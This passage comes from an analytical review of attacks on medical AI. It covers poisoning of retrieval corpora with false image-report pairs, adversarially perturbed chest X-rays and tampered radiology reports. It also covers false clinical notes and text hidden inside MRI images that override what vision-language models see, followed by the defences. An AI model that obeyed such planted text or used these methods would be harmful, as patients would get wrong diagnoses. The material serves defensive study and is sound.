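The clean and attacked scores are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues averaged the clean scores over retrievers but reported the attacked scores for each retriever separately. Some attacked scores are therefore higher than the clean score beside them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 76.12% under attack with CLIP on the IU-Xray yes/no questions, compared with a clean average of 72.60%. CLIP was probably better than the other retrievers for that task, so the higher score does not mean that the attack improved the model.

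A third retriever, SigLIP, has its own clean baseline, which makes the comparison fairer. With it, the models lost a plain average of only 5.8 points, and individual losses ranged from 4.8 to 6.9.

In an ablation, Yang and colleagues removed each half of the attack in turn. In one version, they planted central images with false reports but did not alter the pixels. In the other, they kept the altered images but restored the true reports. The scores of all five models recovered in both versions. The second result indicates that an altered image does little harm if its report is accurate.

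In nearly every comparison, M3Att also lowered scores more than LIAR, an earlier text attack unrelated to the Liar documents. But LIAR was designed for text retrieval, and Yang and colleagues had to adapt it to images, so it was not a strong baseline.

### How realistic the two attackers are

MedThreatRAG and M3Att both assume that an attacker can add image-report pairs to the corpus. In MedThreatRAG, by Zuo and colleagues, the attacker poisons 15 or 35% of the corpus and tunes the false entries to a set of clinical questions. In M3Att, by Yang and colleagues, the attacker adds 40 entries without knowing any questions beforehand. The M3Att scenario is far more plausible for a hospital, where a contributor might add a few dozen false studies but could hardly replace a third of the archive.

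M3Att still requires more than its description suggests, because the attacker needs a sample of images like those in the corpus. Yang and colleagues suggest extracting this sample by querying the system, but they state that the attacker cannot see what the system retrieves. The attacker could instead use a public dataset such as MIMIC-CXR, if its images resemble the hospital's.

The attacker must also be able to measure how each change to an image moves its embedding. Even the black-box version of the attack, which does not use the encoder's parameters, needs repeated similarity scores from the encoder. These are easy to get from a public encoder such as CLIP, and all three retrievers in the study are public. A hospital with a private encoder whose scores are not exposed would be harder to attack, though an attacker could try tuning the images on a public encoder in case the effect transfers.

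Both attacks are designed to lower the quality of answers in general, and neither lets the attacker pick a victim. They would suit a saboteur better than someone who wanted to promote a drug or harm one patient. An attacker could plant pairs about a single disease, but neither study measured how well that works. No test of either attack on a model released in 2026 appears to have been published.

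### Altering the patient's image instead

An attacker targeting a particular patient can alter that patient's image instead of the corpus. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that use a new chest X-ray to search a collection of written reports. Small changes to the X-ray cause the retriever to give the model genuine reports of a disease the patient does not have.

The attacker chooses a few reports of the false disease and looks for a change to the image that minimises

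loss = −log( *F* / (*F* + *T*) )

*F* is the sum of the altered image's similarities to the false reports, each first passed through an exponential function that magnifies the differences between them. *T* is the same quantity for the true report. The loss approaches zero as the image becomes more similar to the false reports and less similar to the true one.

The attacker does not know which encoder the hospital uses, so the algorithm searches for a change that works on several public encoders at once. It penalises changes that affect the encoders differently, then refines the result on encoders it had held back. The attacker hopes that a change that misleads all of these encoders will also mislead the hospital's.

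Shang and colleagues began with 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal. The attack succeeded if the system's report on the altered image indicated pneumonia or, in a second task, oedema. The table gives the success rates for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med, by retriever and by the largest change allowed to any pixel (as a share of the full brightness range).

| Retriever | 0.8% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
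|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 66% | 93% |
| MONET | 14% | 63% | 87% |

Shang and colleagues report an average success rate of over 90% with suitable settings. At the largest change, the average across the three retrievers was 93% in this test, but 82 to 83% for oedema and for the general model LLaVA on either task. A change of 12.5% may also be visible. The choice of retriever mattered most when the changes were small.

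PMC-CLIP was so fragile that two older attacks also succeeded at least 93% of the time with LLaVA-Med on the pneumonia task. A test with random noise of the same strength would have shown whether the attacks needed a carefully tuned change to mislead the retriever.

The collection of reports made the attack easier. Half of the 2,000 reports for the pneumonia task described pneumonia and half were normal, so random retrieval would return a pneumonia report half the time. Few hospital archives are so evenly split. Both vision-language models tested, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, are also small and old by current standards.

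Processing the image before retrieval gave partial protection. Shang and colleagues tried random resizing, coarser brightness levels, compression, and adding and then removing noise. The attack still succeeded 39 to 57% of the time.

Medusa calls for different precautions from the attacks on the corpus because it leaves no poisoned entry for an operator to delete. It affects only the patient whose image the attacker alters, and the attacker needs access to that image before the system processes it. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone might alter an image to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim compensation.

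The doctor, however, can look at the same X-ray and see healthy lungs. In some cases the text alone might raise suspicion. One report that Shang and colleagues present as a successful attack diagnosed pneumonia in both lungs but also described the lungs as clear.

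## Altered radiology reports and summaries

An attacker who can edit a patient's record does not need to tune an image. Changing the written report takes only a keyboard, and the model that summarises the report often has no image to compare it with. The attacker can alter a report in three ways:

- Change a term, so that "mild" becomes "severe", "left" becomes "right" or "no evidence of" becomes "cannot exclude".
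- Remove a conclusion, so that one point of the impression disappears and everything that remains is true.
- Supply a false report, either invented or taken from another patient.

Suppose the impression for the woman with the embolism has one point on the clots and one on the small nodule, and someone deletes the point on the clots. A model that summarises impressions for patients then produces a summary that mentions only the nodule. A second model drafts discharge advice from that summary and recommends a repeat scan in a few months to check whether the nodule has grown. Both models processed their input correctly, but neither received the findings, which still describe the clots. A doctor who read only the impression would also miss the clots.

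### Testing six models on altered impressions

Paschali and colleagues ran a large test of changed terms and removed conclusions. They began with a dictionary of 247 medical terms and 985 replacements. Software extracted the terms from real impressions, and an embedding model proposed replacements that were related in meaning but not synonymous. A radiologist then reviewed the dictionary, which covered diseases, anatomy, locations, findings, types of scan, descriptors such as "mild", and expressions of confidence such as "no evidence". For measurements, the eighth category, the software changed the numbers directly.

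The researchers altered 13,801 reports: 5,125 on abdominal CT scans, 3,676 on CT scans of the lung arteries and 5,000 on MRI scans. In some versions they replaced up to 1, 4 or 16 terms in each impression. In others they removed the point with the most medical terms, or up to three such points. If an impression had only one sentence, they removed just a keyword.

The main experiment used 100 reports from each of three collections. Six models wrote patient-friendly summaries of the original and altered impressions: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MedGemma (27 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). Each model summarized every impression twice, once with a one-sentence prompt and once with a detailed one. With 300 reports, six models, two prompts and five kinds of alteration, this produced 18,000 pairs of summaries. For each pair, GPT-5 extracted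 the findings from both impressions and both summaries, then scored the summary of the altered version. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026.

This is a test of robustness rather than a simulation of an intruder's edits. To cover the whole dictionary, the software favoured the terms it had used least, and it sometimes made 16 changes to one impression. An intruder would change the one or two words that mattered and make them fit the rest of the report. Some of the swaps, such as "embolus" to "atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung), deliberately imitate severe dictation errors, and a radiologist would probably find them odd.

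### What the summaries kept, lost and added

The table shows results for the three models with the most complete published figures. Each range spans the results from the two prompts. A summary counted as faithful only if it kept the condition, location, severity and certainty of the unaltered findings. A hallucination was any finding, description or recommendation that did not come from the impressions.

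| Measure | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, terms changed | 85.1–85.9% | 70.3–75.6% | 67.0–71.3% |
| Faithful, conclusions removed | 94.2–95.0% | 88.3–91.3% | 83.2–87.0% |
| Hallucination, terms changed | 28.1–30.1% | 35.3–36.4% | 41.4–41.9% |
| Hallucination, conclusions removed | 14.0–18.2% | 23.3–27.5% | 23.3–27.5% |

The published range for hallucinations after removal covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MedGemma together. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 did much worse. When terms had changed, fewer than half of their summaries were faithful and more than 60% contained a hallucination.

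These rates do not show how many hallucinations the alterations caused, because GPT-5 did not score summaries of unaltered impressions for comparison. The alterations probably caused some of them, since the odds of a hallucination were 1.86 times as high when up to 16 terms were changed as when one was.

Two radiologists and GPT-5 each checked 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini, and at least two of the three found a hallucination in 66 of them (63%). That is more than double the rate GPT-5 alone found for GPT-5-mini in the main experiment. Unless the sample was unusual, the radiologists flagged hallucinations much more often than GPT-5 did, and the published rates are too low by their standard.

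The 66 summaries contained 100 hallucinations. Of these, 45 were follow-up recommendations with no basis in the impression, and only two were invented diseases. A summary can therefore contain medical advice that no doctor gave. If someone has changed "mild" to "severe", the summarizing model may add advice suited to a severe condition before a second model is involved.

Paschali and colleagues also measured how often an altered term failed to appear in the summary.

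| Altered term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Expressions of confidence | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Diseases | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| "Suspicious" | 52.2% | 58.7% |
| "Adjacent" | 26.9% | 32.1% |
| "Substantial" | 23.7% | 26.8% |

Both models usually kept the name of the disease but were more likely to omit its severity, its location or the radiologist's certainty. In one case, an alteration changed the enlargement of lymph nodes near the right lung from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only that the nodes were enlarged. This omission kept the false severity from the patient, but the model might also have omitted "marked" if it had been correct.

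The true miss rates may be somewhat lower. GPT-5 listed the differences between the two summaries, and software searched that list for the altered terms, allowing for plurals and other endings, so a summary that put an altered term in everyday words could have counted as a miss.

### Why removal works so well

The summaries reflected the removal of conclusions much more reliably than changes to terms. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the removal in 86.8 to 89.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so in 88.7 to 90.2%. When terms were changed, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the changes in 39.0 to 39.9% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42.0 to 43.4%.

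Paschali and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, though for an attacker the same figures amount to a success rate of nearly 90%. They suggest that a removal leaves a conspicuous gap in the source, but the gap is conspicuous only to someone who has the original. The model receives a shorter impression that seems complete, and it reflects the removal just by summarising what is left.

The 39.9% figure for changed terms probably understates what a careful attacker could achieve, because it includes impressions with up to 16 changes, and a summary had to include every change to count as fully reflecting them. The odds of this were about twice as high with one changed term as with the two stronger settings.

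### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but an overall macro-F1 of about 0.55 is not high. On a yes/no question where nine out of ten summaries deserve the same mark, a judge that always gave that mark would score

(0.95 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.47

because its F1 would be about 0.95 for the common mark and 0 for the rare one. The marks in this study were also unbalanced, though the exact shares differed from measure to measure. The two radiologists reached only 0.50 on whether a summary preserved certainty and 0.46 on whether it contained a hallucination. GPT-5's agreement with them on these two measures was 0.52 to 0.54. All three assessors agreed better, at 0.59 to 0.61, on whether the summary reflected the alteration. That was also the harder question to agree on by chance, because it had three possible marks.

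The ranking of the models depends partly on the judge. When MedGemma replaced GPT-5 as the judge, it rated its own summaries the most faithful and placed Qwen 3 near the top, although GPT-5 had judged fewer than half of Qwen 3's summaries faithful after term changes. Paschali and colleagues describe the two judges' rankings as consistent, but Qwen 3's position seems inconsistent with that description. GPT-5-mini did well with both judges, so its lead over the smaller models is more credible than the exact percentages.

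### When a faithful summary spreads a falsehood

In one of the study's examples, the original impression described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence of" cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder). The altered version changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence of" to "cannot exclude". The model's output for the patient repeated both changes.

This summary got full marks. It preserved the unaltered fact that the wall was thickened, reflected both changes, matched the certainty of the altered impression and added nothing. That score is right for a test of summarising, because the study treats the source text as true and tests whether the patient learns what it contains. But if an attacker had altered the report, the model's accurate summary would lead the patient to believe something false.

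No other response would clearly have been better. If the model had left out the possible inflammation, it would have lost marks here, and the same omission would endanger any patient with a genuine "cannot exclude". Writing "no evidence of inflammation" would have been right only by accident, since nothing in the altered impression supported it. The phrase "cannot exclude" is not itself a sign of tampering, because radiologists often use it. The reverse change is more dangerous, because if "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" became "no evidence of pulmonary embolism", a faithful summary could persuade a doctor to stop looking.

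A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *s* be the chance that a summary passes on a term as written, and let *q* be the chance that someone has altered the term. If the model treats genuine and altered terms alike, then

chance that the reader gets a false term = *q* × *s*

chance that the reader does not get the true term = *q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*)

GPT-5-mini passed on about 79% of altered descriptors. If a model passes on true and altered descriptors at the same rate, and one report in a thousand is altered, raising that rate from 79% to 95% would increase the chance of a false term in the summary only from 0.08% to 0.10%. The chance of losing the true term would fall from 21% to 5%, so a hospital should still want faithful summaries. For a patient whose report has been altered, however, the same improvement raises the chance that the summary contains the false term from 79%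 to 95%.

A model can detect an altered impression only by comparing it with something else, such as the findings or the scan, so better summarising cannot solve this problem.

### A false report beside the image

Vision-language models often follow the accompanying text even when it contradicts the scan. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten such models on 240 chest X-rays with accurate or misleading documents. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding, chose a plausible wrong one and rewrote three documents to support the wrong one, keeping the side, severity and other details the same. The documents were the stated reason for the X-ray, the report on an earlier X-ray and a preliminary note on the current one. The models had to choose one of 12 findings.

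The table gives accuracy for the three commercial models and the two medical ones.

| Model | Image only | Accurate note | False reason for scan | False earlier report | False note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 31.7% | 64.6% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
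| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 20.4% |

Across the ten models, a false note overturned an average of 78.1% of the answers that had been correct from the image alone. In 85.3% of those cases, the model switched to the finding the note supported. A false earlier report overturned 60.9% of correct answers, and a false reason for the scan overturned 45.6%.

Misleading images gave an attacker much less control. An earlier X-ray from a different patient made 35.7% of correct answers wrong, but only 18.0% of the new errors matched the finding in that X-ray. No separate test checked whether models could recognise the wrong finding in the images, so part of the difference may come from weaker cues.

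Genuine documents also changed some correct answers, 13.3% with an accurate note, 28.1% with the real earlier report and 31.3% with the real reason for the scan. The false note therefore changed about 65 percentage points more of the correct answers than the accurate note did, but the false reason for the scan changed only 14 points more than the real one.

The models also read X-rays poorly. None got more than 36% right from the image alone, and guessing would have scored about 8%, so some correct answers were probably lucky. This would explain why a false reason for the scan made many correct answers wrong but lowered GPT-5.5's overall accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

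A model that reads images this badly has good reason to trust the note. The break-even formula for retrieved documents applies here too, with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 70.8% with an accurate note, 10.8% with a false one and 30.4% with none:

(70.8 − 30.4) / (70.8 − 10.8) ≈ 67%

GPT-5.5 would do better with the notes than without them unless more than two thirds were false. But the accurate notes came from the final report, so they practically contained the answer. Real preliminary notes would help less, so a smaller share of false notes would cancel their benefit.

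The test conditions probably made the models easier to mislead than they would be in practice. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not express doubt, and the commercial ones ran with minimal reasoning. In a follow-up, Lee and colleagues tried two other prompts with GPT-5.5 on the 73 X-rays it had originally read correctly. Telling the model that the image was the main evidence made no clear difference. A second prompt, which told it to prefer the image whenever the text conflicted with it, reduced the share of answers overturned by a false note from 76.7% to 41.1%, and by a false earlier report from 54.8% to 37.0%. The researchers did not repeat the tests with accurate documents, so it is unclear how much useful information the model would ignore under the second prompt.

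### A false report inside the image

An attacker can also place the false report in the scan itself, much like the prompt injections in Clusmann and colleagues' cancer images. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 brain MRI studies. Ten models, none validated for clinical diagnosis, judged whether each study showed a tumour. The paper analysed 27,000 answers across five conditions, including clean images, a visible false report, a false report that human reviewers could not see, and a multi-stage defensive prompt.

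The table gives median results across the models. The false-positive rate is the share of tumour-free studies in which a model reported a tumour.

| Condition | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 69% | 41% | – |
| Visible false report | about 3% (inferred) | 100% | 97% |
| Concealed false report | 43% | 84% | 57% |
| Concealed, with defensive prompt | 56% | 67% | 44% |

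The accuracy for the visible report is inferred. In both conditions with a concealed report, accuracy and attack success add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have counted every wrong answer as a successful attack. If they did the same for the visible report, median accuracy fell from 69% to about 3%. This is far worse than guessing and suggests that the models repeated the report both when it falsely described a tumour and when it falsely ruled one out. With the visible report, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study.

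By the same inference, the concealed attack's success rate overstates its effect. The models were wrong on about 31% of clean images, so the concealed report added about 26 points to the error rate. The defensive prompt recovered half of that loss, raising accuracy from 43% to 56%. Even with the prompt, three of the models reported a tumour in every tumour-free study that contained a concealed report.

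Akbasli and colleagues conclude that prompts offer too little protection. Similarly, the more effective prompt for GPT-5.5 on chest X-rays did not prevent a large share of the damage. In both cases, the prompt instructs the model to treat text as unreliable but leaves that text in its input.

### Details that do not exist

Chatbots often accepted the invented medical terms that Mahmud Omar's team at Mount Sinai put in fictional cases. Such terms should be easier to detect than other false details because they could not be true of any patient. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the hospital's chief AI officer warns that "a single misleading phrase can prompt a confident yet entirely wrong answer."

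Omar's team counted a model's acceptance of a false detail as a failure, whereas Paschali and colleagues counted a summary that passed one on as a success. Both choices suit their tasks, because a model that gives clinical advice should flag a disease that does not exist, and a model that summarises a report should not silently change it. But hospital software may use one model for both tasks, and a prompt that encourages faithful summaries could make the model less likely to flag a suspicious report.

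The invented terms were also easier to detect than an altered report would be. A model can use its training to detect an unfamiliar disease, but not to determine whether a particular patient's gallbladder wall is mildly or severely thickened, because both are common. The failures with invented terms therefore suggest that models would seldom flag a plausible alteration, although the rates from the two experiments are not comparable because the tasks differed.

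Newer models are not necessarily better at handling such cases. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 with the team's earlier methods. In a test of social bias with 500 emergency cases, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. That result concerns bias, not false details, but it is a reason to test each new model instead of assuming that it is at least as safe as the last.

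The team's 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which included the discharge notes with a false recommendation, was much larger, using 3.4 million prompts according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. Existing safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones when both used familiar clinical language. An altered report already uses that language because a radiologist wrote almost all of it.

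*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of published tests, classifies the 2025 experiment by Omar's team as not mimicking real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. It classifies Clusmann and colleagues' attacks on cancer images the same way, for the same reason. By that standard, no test of a deliberate attack could count as realistic, though the distinction is useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

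A model has a better chance of detecting altered text if it can compare it with the original. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* uses 500 emergency and inpatient cases from 12 fields of medicine. In each case, the model receives an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered version, and must choose the more trustworthy one. This is a realistic test for guidelines, since a corpus may well contain both versions. But an altered report usually replaces the original, so the model may have nothing to compare it with.

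### When a second model relies on the summary

In the example of the woman with the embolism, the most serious harm came at the second step, when a model drafted advice from a summary that omitted the clots. Few experiments follow a false statement from one model to another. The closest may be *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which examines how padding and unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes affect the models that later read them.

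For the unsupported diagnoses, the study compares a model's summary of a distorted record with its summary of a control version. It counts an error as having spread if the added condition appears only in the summary of the distorted record. It also records how often that summary presents the condition as confirmed, because the notes may have mentioned it only as a possibility. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the distorted record, and disagreed with the automatic evaluator on two pairs.

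Comparison with a control summary would also suit altered radiology reports, because it separates errors that come from the record from errors the model would have made anyway. But the distortions imitate the mistakes of note-writing software, while an attacker could choose a diagnosis that fits the patient's symptoms and would be harder for a later reader to question.

*Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes 30 complex cases, each with an early error that could lead to unsafe treatment if nobody noticed it. A system of several cooperating AI agents scored 4.07 points higher than a single general-purpose model. Because the score covers eight measures, including diagnostic accuracy, completeness and clarity of reasoning, it does not show how often the planted error reached the treatment plan. Thirty cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

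The clearest measurements come from finance. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines a chain of AI agents that write financial analyses. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text, not the source documents. The chance that a false claim escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. Without checks, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end, and a check on the final text reduced this only to 58.4%.

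This happens because each agent turns checkable facts into more general statements. A false revenue figure is easy to check against a company's accounts, but the confident story a later agent builds on it contains no figure to check. The researchers argue that the same will happen in any field where facts turn into narrative, although they tested only finance.

Radiology reports similarly lose detail as they are summarized. The CT findings for the woman with the embolism give the ratio of her ventricles' widths. The impression reduces this to strain on the right heart, and a patient-friendly summary might mention only extra pressure on the heart. If someone changed the ratio in the findings, a doctor could find the error by measuring the ventricles again, but a second model given only the impression or the summary would have no measurement to check.

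Hospitals have an advantage over the chain in the finance experiment. The scan usually remains in the record even if someone changes the report. If only the impression was changed, the original findings also remain, and hospital software could give them to the second model along with the summary. In the woman's case, that model would then have a description of clots in both lungs that contradicted a summary about a nodule, although the chest X-ray experiments suggest that it might still follow the wrong document.

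## Checks before a document enters the corpus

An input-stage defence checks documents before the model relies on them. Operators can first apply one when a document is submitted to the corpus. They can't compare a planted guideline passage with a scan, as a hospital can with an altered radiology report, but they decide what enters the corpus and can check it while no patient is waiting.

Zuo and colleagues end their paper on MedThreatRAG with guidelines for such checks:

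- Text: compare new text with medical ontologies, detect negations, have a language model score its consistency, and send doubtful items to experts.
- Images: look for near-copies, computer-generated images and images unlike the rest of the corpus, then hold them for review or rank them lower.
- Pairs: score whether the report contradicts the image, and drop pairs that strongly conflict.
- The whole corpus: keep signed provenance logs and earlier snapshots, monitor the system live, and let clinicians veto any retrieved document that affects a patient's care.

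The paper proposes these controls but does not test them. Zuo and colleagues claim that their design is safer than Medical Graph RAG and about as fast, but they measured neither safety nor speed. Medical Graph RAG is a system that draws its answers from a graph of medical knowledge.

### Where the document came from

The simplest control is a list of permitted sources. An assistant limited to NICE guidelines cannot retrieve a forged web page, however closely the page matches the doctor's question. The list stops outsiders who edit Wikipedia or publish a website, but not an insider who changes a NICE document after the hospital has downloaded it.

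Signed provenance closes part of that gap. The publisher runs the document through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The publisher then signs the fingerprint with a private key, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key:

valid = Verify(public key, hash(document received), signature)

A signature check will detect that someone has changed the date on an old embolism guideline after it was signed. But a signature shows only who issued a text, not whether it is true, so a journal deceived by a fraudulent author will sign the false paper too.

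The publisher signs the whole guideline, but the retriever returns chunks of it. An insider could edit a chunk in the database without invalidating the publisher's signature, unless the operator also signs each chunk after splitting the document.

Version checks compare a document with the publisher's current list. They mostly catch outdated documents that nobody replaced, such as an old guideline, but could also stop some of the strongest text attacks. CorruptRAG and PURPOSE both rely on invented updates, and an operator can look up whether the American Heart Association has issued one. The check is much less useful if the forger attributes the change to an obscure trial that no guideline body has reviewed.

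Retraction checks work only after someone has exposed a bad paper, so the operator has to repeat them for papers already in the corpus. Patil and colleagues cite a view from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, that AI tools may help detect retracted or problematic studies but are not ready to write high-quality reviews on their own.

### What the document claims

A medical ontology is a structured vocabulary of diseases, drugs and anatomy. A knowledge graph links these concepts in statements like "apixaban – treats – pulmonary embolism". Software can extract similar statements from a new document and flag any that contradict the graph. It must also detect negation, since "treats" and "does not treat" differ by only a few words.

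Checking a passage against a knowledge graph should catch a claim that a standard anticoagulant causes embolisms. The check is much weaker on new claims. A graph built before February 2026 might flag the genuine embolism guideline for the same reason it would flag an invented revision. A graph of general knowledge also cannot show whether the embolism in another patient's report was acute or chronic.

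The other drawback is false alarms. When Alber and colleagues used a graph to check model outputs, about one in five flags was wrong. False documents are probably much rarer in a hospital's corpus than harmful responses were in that test. Suppose one new document in a thousand is false, and a graph check catches nine in ten of those but also flags 2% of genuine documents. The operator would see about 22 false alarms for every false document caught.

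### Filters for abnormal entries

Other filters look for entries that are unusual or suspiciously alike, without assessing the claims in them. A near-duplicate filter could remove some of the texts planted by an attack such as PoisonedRAG, which used five for each question, if the attacker made them too similar. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking images similar fingerprints, so it can match a copied X-ray even after small changes to its pixels. M3Att starts from a real X-ray and rewrites the report, so finding the same X-ray in a public dataset with a different report would be good evidence of tampering.

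Yang and colleagues tested M3Att against three filters that clean the corpus before retrieval. Image clustering groups images by embedding, then removes dense groups of near-identical images and sparse groups of outliers. Text clustering does the same for reports. Image-text consistency removes pairs whose image and report have a low cosine similarity. They did not test perceptual hashing.

They also tested four filters at retrieval. One removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and another removes results unlike the other top results. The last two remove entries whose similarity to the question is unusually high or too low. The table shows how often at least one poisoned entry still reached the top results on IU-Xray with CLIP.

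| Filter | Ranked first | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Improbable text | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Unlike other results | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| Unusually high score | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Low score | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

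The image-text consistency filter cut the top-five retrieval rate by 18 percentage points, or nearly a quarter, although Yang and colleagues describe retrieval success as largely unchanged by all three corpus filters. Their description is fair for the two clustering filters. The altered pixels may have moved some images away from their own reports in the embedding space. The consistency filter lowered the top-one rate by less than 3 points, so it would help a system that gives the model five entries much more than one that gives it only the first.

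Yang and colleagues report how much poison got through but not how many genuine entries each filter removed, so the results do not show how much genuine material would be lost in achieving that improvement. They also tested each filter separately, so a combination might do better.

### Why plausible wording gets through

The filter for improbable text relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens:

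perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The filter can catch random strings that an algorithm has tuned to attract a retriever, because they have high perplexity, but a rewritten radiology report does not have high perplexity. Suppose a forger changes one word in a 60-token report, and the new word is half as probable as the old one. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of 2^(1/60), or about 1.2%. Perplexity surely varies by much more than that among genuine reports.

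M3Att also uses ordinary false diagnoses so that the model will accept them. This gets the altered reports past a filter too, because a report of pulmonary oedema is as ordinary as one of viral pneumonia. The report is wrong only about the image it accompanies, and a filter that examines only the text cannot detect that error.

The poisoned images are even harder to catch as outliers. M3Att places them near the centre of a cluster, so a filter that removes the most distant images will remove genuine ones first. This may be why poison reached the top three slightly more often after text clustering and two of the retrieval filters, although these small differences could be due to chance.

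Image-text consistency checks compare an entry's image with its text using cosine similarity, the same measure that MedThreatRAG's cross-modal attack deliberately raises. Zuo and colleagues recommend scoring contradiction instead. This is the right test in principle, but it requires a model that can read the image, and the models in the MC-CXR tests read X-rays so poorly that they would probably reject many genuine pairs.

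Their recommended filter for unusual images has a similar weakness. Zuo and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that keeps each false pair close to a genuine pair in the embedding space, so a filter that used the same embeddings would have little to detect.

### Expert review and rollback

An expert can apply knowledge that no filter has, but reviewing a large corpus is slow. At two minutes per report, one radiologist would need about 6,700 hours, or roughly four working years, to review 200,000 reports. A panel could review NICE's 300 guidelines far more easily.

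Experts also miss subtle changes, as the two doctoral candidates did when they searched for M3Att's rewritten reports. If 1% of 10,000 reports were poisoned, a reviewer who caught half of those and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine reports would flag 50 poisoned reports and 594 genuine ones. A radiologist who could see the image might do better, though less so if the attacker had chosen two diseases that look alike.

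Limiting how many entries each contributor can add would reduce the reviewers' work and the number of poisoned entries an attacker could insert. In Yang and colleagues' tests, retrieval success approached 100% when 8% of the corpus was poisoned. A limit would not stop the attack altogether, since M3Att needed only 40 entries.

Some poisoned documents will still get in, so the operator needs a way to remove them. Rollback restores a snapshot of the corpus from before the attack. It is quick, but the operator has to know when the attack began, and every genuine document added since the snapshot is lost too. With a provenance log, the operator can instead delete only the documents from the suspect contributor. Neither repair changes advice that the system has already given. To find the affected patients, the hospital also needs a record of which chunks the model received for each answer.

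Patil and colleagues recommend retesting a system after its retrieval database changes. A fixed set of test questions might reveal a broad attack such as M3Att, but it would miss a false passage about one anticoagulant unless a question concerned that drug.

### A small vetted corpus or a large current one

These checks take time, so an operator has to choose between a small corpus that experts have vetted and a large one that stays current. The small corpus leaves more questions unanswered. Patil and colleagues mention an analysis of 43,329 publications on glioblastoma, one type of brain tumour, and no hospital could vet that many. Vetting also delays updates. If a panel took three months to approve the 2026 embolism guideline, the woman's doctor would get advice based on the old one in the meantime.

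A large corpus gives attackers more ways to insert documents, and its size offers little protection. Xian and colleagues' attack worked nearly as well on the PubMed sample as on the much smaller set of textbooks. But a small corpus is safer only if its maintainers strictly control what is added. In a collection of a few thousand documents that any staff member can add to, a few hundred forgeries would make up a sizeable share.

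The earlier break-even formula can be extended to this choice. Suppose the small corpus has no poison and covers a share *c* of questions, while the large one covers a larger share *C*. As before, *H*, *L* and *B* are the model's accuracy with a helpful document, a Liar document and no document. The large corpus gives more correct answers if the share of its retrieved documents that are poisoned is below

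*p* = ((*C* − *c*) / *C*) × ((*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*))

With invented coverage of 80% for the small corpus and 100% for the large one, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions, the limit is about 2%. The model could already answer most of those questions on its own, so the extra documents add little and even a small amount of poison outweighs their benefit. If the model could answer none of them, *B* would be zero and the limit would rise to about 21%. The case for a large corpus is therefore much stronger for recent findings than for settled treatment.

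This calculation counts every error equally, which favours the large corpus. An assistant with a small corpus can reply that it found no relevant guideline, and the doctor can look elsewhere, but one that retrieves a forgery may confidently recommend the wrong drug.

For treatment questions, a sensible compromise is to search the vetted documents first and the wider literature only when they contain no answer. The operator could immediately admit signed updates from a few guideline bodies and hold everything else for review, which would avoid most of the three-month delay. Attackers would then concentrate on questions that the vetted documents do not cover. No guideline would be available to contradict a forgery on those questions, so answers from the wider literature would need a clear label.

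### What the rules ask of developers

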